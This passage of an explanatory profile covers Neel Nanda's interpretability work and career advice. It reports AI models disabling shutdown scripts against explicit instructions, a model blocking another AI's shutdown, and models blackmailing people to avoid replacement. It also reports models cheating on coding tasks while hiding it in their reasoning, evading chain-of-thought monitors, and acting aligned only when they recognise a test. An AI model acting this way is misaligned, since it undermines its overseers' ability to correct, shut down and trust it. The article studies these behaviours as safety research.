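- When the prompt said that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, resistance fell to zero.
- It also fell to zero when the prompt said that another model would take over and finish the task.
- When the prompt said that the team would wipe the machine after the task, delete the model and replace it with a better one, and asked the model to let this happen, it did.

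The last prompt is the most informative because it threatens the model's existence but lets it finish the task. A model that cared mainly about survival should have resisted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the Google DeepMind team concluded that Gemini had misguidedly tried to complete what it took to be its main goal. They ended the investigation there, without using any of their tools for studying the model's internals.

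A critic in the LessWrong discussion argued instead that the model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but not find this reason strong enough to override a clear order. Another participant replied that a narrower version of this, in which the model protects the one task it has been given, is enough to explain the results, but accepted that they don't rule out a general drive to survive as well. The experiment shows that clear instructions controlled Gemini's behaviour in this setting, but it doesn't show that Gemini has no wish to survive.

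Other models were harder to control. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown script in a follow-up where the prompt put allowing the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". With a slightly weaker instruction to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, codex-mini prevented it in 47% of runs. Nanda's team later acknowledged in a footnote that some of OpenAI's Codex models "occasionally" still resisted, and guessed that models trained for coding may treat the script as a puzzle. Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

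Confusion over a task also seems a poor explanation for a result reported in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI, with which it had a friendly history, in 99.7% of trials. Song, who led the team, told Fortune that the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing any task. Rajamanoharan studied a different behaviour, but this result means we can't assume that his explanation applies to newer Gemini models.

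Nanda thought confused models could still do harm. Rajamanoharan had also looked briefly at an Anthropic test in which models blackmail someone to avoid replacement. A model still resorted to blackmail when told it was human, and still recommended self-preservation when told it was advising another AI. Nanda took this as evidence that the model was not trying to save itself in particular, but he said he did not want models that blackmail people for any reason. He classed such cases as accidents, which need different remedies from misalignment.

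### How long will chains of thought stay useful?

Rajamanoharan could solve his puzzle by reading the reasons Gemini had written down, but models don't always write down their reasons. In a study that Nanda helped with, researchers asked models which of two things was greater and then asked again with the order reversed. The models sometimes contradicted themselves and gave a plausible argument for each answer without mentioning the order.

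Nanda thought it was too strict to demand that a chain of thought always be honest. For him, the important question was whether a model could do something difficult and harmful, such as sabotaging code, without writing down the plan. A model has perhaps 100 layers, which run one after another, so it can take at most about 100 steps in sequence before it must produce a word. Nanda put the practical number at five or ten. The model can then read the word back in and start again from the first layer, so over a long text it can take millions of steps. It therefore needs the written text to work out a complicated plan, but may not need it for an easy one.

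In July 2025, Nanda guessed that reading chains of thought would remain valuable for "maybe another one to three years". He expected several things to erode it. Developers might let models think in lists of numbers, which hold more information than words. Models might become able to plan without writing, or realise that someone was reading. Training for efficiency might also shorten the text too much for people to follow, and o3 already wrote in a clipped shorthand. Developers could do further damage by rewarding chains of thought that look good. When OpenAI researchers tried this, the model kept cheating on programming tasks but stopped mentioning it.

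Sixteen months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). This fits Nanda's expectation that the method would weaken, but it doesn't show that the method has stopped being useful.

### What the team added in December 2025

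In December 2025, Nanda's whole team publicly adopted his views as its approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cited disappointment with reverse engineering as one reason and better opportunities as another. Models had begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they are being tested. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on long chains of thought and on agents that take many actions.

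The post recommends choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of human-level AI go well. Researchers can't yet study future systems, so they also need a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Nanda had recommended "downstream tasks" in July for much the same purpose. The word "proxy" is a reminder that the task is not the goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss real deception.

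The leading example came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour at all in Anthropic's existing tests, because it recognised them as tests. The team took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and computed the difference between their activations:

v = a(test) − a(real user)

They then subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations while it ran, a technique called steering. The model became less likely to treat the situation as a test, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. In a 2025 talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stressed that a simple subtraction based on one pair of prompts had worked where the search for near-complete understanding had been useless.

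The 8% needs careful interpretation because the vector v might contain concepts related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, so subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise have shown. Nanda's team didn't think this had happened, but called it an important possibility to check. The example also only partly fits the team's method. According to the post, Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model, and Lindsey finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check.

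Steering also changes what a model does, whereas in July Nanda had emphasised understanding. In the post, the team accepts that such work isn't mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense, and widens its scope to anything that involves either a model's internals or an explanation of its behaviour.

Some readers objected to how the team chooses problems. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that demanding foreseeable benefits steers people away from important discoveries. Another answered that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The team itself disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to do, and concedes in the post that such research may produce the most important insights. A third commenter doubted the proxies because some methods for extracting a model's secrets work by writing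 part of the model's response for it, and may succeed today only because current models don't check for this.

### The case for full understanding

A few days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing for himself, published the fullest defence of the older aim, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the picture may mislead. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works.

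He denied that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can delete everything outside the circuit they have found and check whether the model still performs the task. In 2022, one such circuit for a simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team could now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team had trained its models from scratch to be easy to interpret, so the comparison is weak evidence about existing models. Gao acknowledged the difference, though he guessed the method could be extended.

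Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's essay and had already responded to much of its argument. He told 80,000 Hours that the ambitious view was reasonable, although he didn't share it. He thought a method that will be useful in two years can probably do something useful now, but admitted that nobody can refute a researcher who expects success later. His team also wrote in a post that ambitious work should be judged, like any other work, by whether it helps with a task. The team had spent months of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful.

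Gao counts a simpler and more faithful circuit as progress in itself, while Nanda wants to see what someone can do with it. Nanda's standard protects better against self-deception. But Gao's point about durability applies to the Sonnet 4.5 result. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, so they have no strong reason to expect the same subtraction to work on its successors.

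### The July 2026 interview

Nanda returned to these subjects in "Understanding the inner thoughts of AI", a 53-minute episode of Google DeepMind's podcast from July 2026. The episode covers monitoring chains of thought for ten minutes, interpretability techniques for almost 17 and auditing models for safety for almost 14, according to timecodes on Moon FM, a podcast directory. These topics are close to the pragmatic programme, but the list doesn't show whether he had revised his forecast or his opinion of any method. The publisher's description of the episode calls interpretability "absolutely essential" for safe AI. Nanda was more modest in his December talk, where he said that interpretability was "not a silver bullet" and that his field would not solve safety by itself.

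## What does he advise on research, careers and working inside an AI company?

By July 2025, Nanda had supervised about 50 junior researchers. Much of his second 80,000 Hours session, which Wiblin dates to 21 July, is about what Nanda had learned from them and from working in a large company.

### Why research taste is slow to learn

Nanda uses "research taste" to mean good intuitions about the high-level decisions in a project. These include choosing a problem, which people often think is all the term means, deciding which lead to follow, and designing an experiment that is easy to run but still tests the hypothesis. Nobody can scientifically predict which research questions will work out, so researchers have to train their intuition, much as developers train a neural network. This takes a lot of good data, which researchers get much faster for some skills than for others.

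| Skill | Time until you know whether you did it well |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Minutes or hours |
| Understanding a concept | Hours |
| Designing an experiment | Days to weeks |
| Choosing a direction within a project | Weeks, perhaps months |
| Choosing a project | Months |

Nanda tells beginners to learn skills such as coding and designing experiments first and rely on a mentor's taste in choosing projects, because that skill takes longest to get feedback on. Someone who runs new code ten times a working day, finishes an experiment every week and completes three projects a year gets about 2,500 lessons a year in coding, 50 in designing experiments and three in choosing projects. Beginners without a mentor can try unambitious projects, such as small improvements to existing papers, and give up the ones that go badly.

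The same difference explains how he can supervise so many people. He puts his researchers in pairs, meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, and often doesn't read their code. They can find most coding mistakes without him, but they would need years to develop his judgement about what to try next, and he can advise them on that in minutes.

### Exploring, understanding and distilling

Nanda divides a project into three stages. Exploring, the stage that leads from a problem to a hypothesis, often takes more than half the time in interpretability. In the shutdown investigation, it ended with the guess that Gemini was confused. People often don't realise that exploring is a stage, so they feel they are failing because they have no hypothesis yet. Others settle on a hypothesis too early and waste weeks on it. He suggests asking "Did I learn anything?" every day or two, and considering a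 different tool if the answer is no.

Understanding means collecting enough evidence to convince yourself. The typical mistake here is to run many experiments, or very thorough ones, without looking for the single experiment that would settle the matter. (At one point in the transcript he swaps the names of these two stages.)

Distilling means convincing people who weren't involved in the research. After months on a project, researchers forget how little of it other people understand, and they try to report everything they did. Readers will remember a few ideas at most, so Nanda builds a paper around those few and shows people drafts to find out what confuses them. He wants any key limitation in the abstract, since many people read nothing else.

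In 2023, Nanda told The Inside View that he had three modes of research: confirming a hypothesis, trying to break it, and "trying to gain surface area", in which he plotted whatever made him curious. He had found the last, undirected mode the most productive. By 2025 he had made exploration the first stage of a sequence and added a regular check on it.

### Four rules

Nanda likes complex, elegant ideas, which he attributes to his training in mathematics, but he has found this taste misleading. The research philosophy he described to 80,000 Hours is partly meant to guard against it.

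1. Keep methods simple. Every extra part is more work and can break, so it should stay only if the method would be clearly worse without it.
2. Try the obvious first. His team did so in the shutdown investigation. Researchers who find this dull should look for problems that simple methods can't solve.
3. Test on downstream tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts. Nanda used to measure how closely an explanation matched the model's true algorithm. He is now less convinced that there is one true algorithm to match, and finds it hard to say what capturing 95% of a model's behaviour would mean.
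4. Distrust results. Most hypotheses are false. Interpretability researchers also tend to claim both that something works and why it works, and there are often other explanations they haven't thought of.

The second rule still allows work on new methods, as long as their developers are honest about how the methods currently compare with established ones. Nanda accepts that a technique may start well behind and end up much better.

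### A paper that needed correcting twice

His example for the last rule is *A Toy Model of Universality*, his paper with Chughtai and Chan. They trained small networks on group composition, which means combining two operations into one. In the main experiment, the operations were the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

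The idea for an explanation came from a conversation at a party. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. It then scores each of the 120 candidate answers by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes that candidate and adding up the diagonal. For the most important matrices, this sum is the number of objects back in their original places, minus one. The right answer scores 4 because it returns all five objects, while a wrong answer leaves at least two out of place and scores at most 2.

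The evidence looked strong. Two sets of such scores explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The team also reported finding the matrices in the parameters and their product in the neurons. Deleting the parts that were essential according to the theory ruined the network's performance.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up but reached a different conclusion. The only matrix multiplication they found involved single numbers that record whether a rearrangement is "odd" or "even". Almost every neuron instead sorted rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

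A neuron can check for this set by subtraction. It gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to place 2. If the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1, the neuron computes 2 − 2 = 0, and the object has arrived. If the second fills place 1 from place 4, the neuron computes −2 − 2 = −4, and the object has gone elsewhere. Checking all 25 combinations of starting place and final place is enough to identify the answer.

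Real neurons in this network turn negative results into zero, so −4 would look like a match, and the network needs extra neurons to correct the error. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would do better if negative results became positive. When they made that change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the remaining error fell, an improvement the matrix theory doesn't predict. They also showed that scores from counting shared cosets correlate with the matrix scores, so matching the network's outputs couldn't show which theory was right.

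Nanda had encouraged the criticism, and the team thanks him in the acknowledgements for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. In his 2023 interview with The Inside View, he mentioned a "fairly compelling rebuttal" that he hadn't read yet, presumably an early version of this work, and said his paper might not have supported its claims.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) made the second correction. It connected the two theories by finding that the matrices do matter, but act by moving a small set of points onto one another. For five objects, the main set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, so rearranging the objects corresponds to rearranging the points.

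Wu and colleagues then tested whether their explanation was complete enough to be useful. They wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, and the program runs three times faster than trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Nanda says, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure." He has reason for doubt, since the program couldn't guarantee that accuracy for more than half of the networks.

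The episode is also relevant to his modular addition result. *A Toy Model of Universality* mostly copied that study's tests, and in this case they failed to rule out a rival algorithm. However, Wu and colleagues cite later work that uses an explanation of modular addition to derive limits on a network's error, which counts in favour of the older result.

### Starting a career

Nanda finds that newcomers, especially academics, read too much before they begin, and some feel they need to read at least 20 papers first. He told 80,000 Hours that the field has few concepts to learn and that a free online notebook is enough to start. He recommends working through ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, then choosing an interesting paper to replicate and extend. The purpose is to learn, which people still do when they discover after two weeks that a project was a bad idea.

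They also need less mathematics than many expect. Nanda lists linear algebra, probability, and the basics of information theory and vector calculus, and he cares more about fluency than about knowing theorems. Wiblin suspected that this was easy for Nanda to say, given his record in mathematical olympiads. Nanda agreed that quickness with abstract ideas helps, but said he knew excellent researchers from very different backgrounds. His work on rearrangements drew on a specialised branch of algebra, presumably one of the "few niche exceptions" he mentioned.

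He thinks it is a mistake to enter a field without using language models. He would rather ask a model for test questions on a paper than for a summary. To get honest criticism of a draft, he tells the model that someone else wrote it. In July 2025 he rated models as decent junior researchers but poor experts, though that judgement is now out of date.

He recommends MATS to people who want supervision. Participants work full-time in Berkeley for a couple of months and meet a mentor about once a week. He said that with this much supervision, newcomers can often produce papers for top conferences within three or four months. Participants have ranged from undergraduates to professors. Their success doesn't show how much the mentoring adds, because his application process is unusually demanding and he selects people who can already work fairly independently.

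Nanda has no PhD and joked that avoiding one was the most important thing he did, but his advice is milder. He sees a PhD as a place to learn, so he says a student who is offered a better research job at a serious organisation should take leave or drop out. He had recently persuaded Josh Engels to leave a PhD early and join his team, and admitted that he was "very biased". But he thinks a PhD can be the better place to learn to set a new research agenda, since students often have more freedom than employees. In either setting, he believes the supervisor matters more than the institution's name, and he advises applicants to talk privately with a supervisor's current students.

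His advice has changed most on which field to choose. In 2023 he told The Inside View that interpretability had 30 to 50 researchers and joked that people should hurry if they wanted to get in early. By 2025 hundreds worked in it, and he thought it attracted more than its share of talent because the puzzles are so appealing. He advised anyone roughly indifferent between fields to choose a less crowded one, such as AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He thought people unusually suited to interpretability, for instance because they need quick feedback to stay motivated, should still consider it. He had already made that exception for himself in 2023, when he said he would stay even if another field were twice as impactful, because enjoying the work made him so much more productive.

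His advice on method also changed. In 2023 he urged researchers to believe that they could fully understand a model's algorithms, and called machine learning's focus on benchmarks "fundamentally the wrong mindset" for interpretability. Two years later he wanted measurable tasks and strong baselines. He still insisted on scepticism and on getting started quickly.

Nanda attributes his own success mostly to luck. He joined a tiny field just before it grew, which made him one of its most experienced people within a few years. Someone joining today's crowded field can't repeat that, but he recommends creating more chances for luck by meeting people, publishing things and accepting opportunities with little downside. He once wrote a blog post every day for a month to overcome his perfectionism.

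Nanda told listeners to take his advice "with a mountain of salt", because people differ and tend to seek out advice that encourages what they already do too much. For example, a perfectionist may need to hear "you can just do things", while an impulsive person may need the opposite advice. He trusts his research advice more because he has watched dozens of people try it, though he selected those people and nearly all of them worked in one field.

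### Getting a company to use a safety technique

A good paper isn't enough to get a technique into a product. Nanda learned this partly from a new team at Google DeepMind, led by Arthur Conmy, a MATS alumnus, that develops interpretability tools for use in the company's models. He told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a leading model consider whether the technique solves a problem they care about, what side effects it has, how much it costs to run, and how hard it is to implement.

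He illustrated the last of these with an imaginary "Golden Rule Gemini". Its developers would find the direction for "be ethical" in the model's activations and turn it up, as Anthropic did with the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. The alternative is a separate classifier that reads only the model's text. Nanda mainly compared how the two would be implemented, and the first two rows of the table below extend his reasoning.

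| Test | Changing activations | Separate text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does the model actually behave better? | Does it catch the harmful text? |
| Side effects | Could alter or worsen any answer | Could block harmless users |
| Running cost | Tiny | Low for a small classifier, high for a large language model on every request |
| Implementation | Engineers must alter complex, highly optimised code that many teams share | Engineers can leave the model's code alone |

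The extra arithmetic for Golden Rule Gemini is trivial, but every team that uses the shared code has to check whether the change could break its work. The classifier meets less resistance. A probe presumably falls between the two, because it needs access to the model's activations but doesn't change its computation.

Nanda said academics often overlook side effects. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will flag 10,000 in every ten million, and many papers never measure this error rate.

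His remedy is to find colleagues who want the technique for their own reasons, even if those have little to do with long-term safety. Once the company runs a monitor for some commercial purpose, a safety team can ask for a small addition to it. Bringing finished code also helps. Researchers outside the company can't do this, so he advises them to try to convince its safety team that the idea deserves more testing, and to talk to the team's junior members, who have more time than its leaders.

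Wiblin said that Beth Barnes, an earlier guest, thought technical researchers often join AI companies hoping to influence big decisions but lack the skills to do it. Nanda saw some truth in this and said that joining a company because you care about safety is not a plan. He explained that a few senior people at DeepMind, such as his manager, Rohin Shah, deal with the rest of the organisation, and most researchers help by giving them evidence and tools that work. Shah's influence depends on decision-makers trusting him as a technical adviser, so Nanda wants the safety team to call out scaremongering as well as real dangers.

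### Does safety work speed up dangerous progress?

In February 2023, Nanda told AXRP that interpretability might help developers build more powerful AI. He called this "by far my strongest guess" for how his work could do more harm than good. His example was S4, a new type of network intended to compete with transformers. Its developers had compared it with induction heads, which he had helped discover, and he thought his work might have inspired theirs. He was relaxed about publishing studies of small models and particular circuits, but he worried about research that could improve the most advanced models, including work to find and fix specific faults in them.

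By 2025 he was encouraging people to find and fix such faults. Wiblin quoted a line from Nanda's notes saying that safety work which doesn't advance capabilities a bit is probably bad safety work. Nanda argued that safety research tries to make models do what people want, which makes them more useful. Models that cheat on tasks, invent facts or give in to jailbreaks are both less safe and harder to sell. If a safety technique could never improve a product, he would ask how it was supposed to make models behave better. He made an exception for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities, which helps in a different way.

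Nanda's test for research is "Does this differentially advance safety?", not whether it advances capabilities at all. A method for detecting deception might pass even if it also made a model more reliable for customers, while a method that only made the model faster would fail. But he offered no way to measure the difference, and people could easily misuse the distinction to justify capabilities research.

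Wiblin objected that if safety work makes a product better, the company will pay for it anyway, so a safety researcher adds little. Nanda replied that companies aren't that efficient. They have no staff dedicated to finding missed opportunities, and many engineers prefer to fix the problems they can already see. When a safety problem becomes urgent, they will use the standard fix of training the model on more examples of good behaviour. He expected that to fail for deception, and wanted better tools ready before anyone urgently needed them.

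This is a good answer to the claim that safety researchers are redundant, but it doesn't address his 2023 worry that other developers would use what he published to build more powerful systems. A technique that no company would otherwise have developed in time can still speed up competitors' work.
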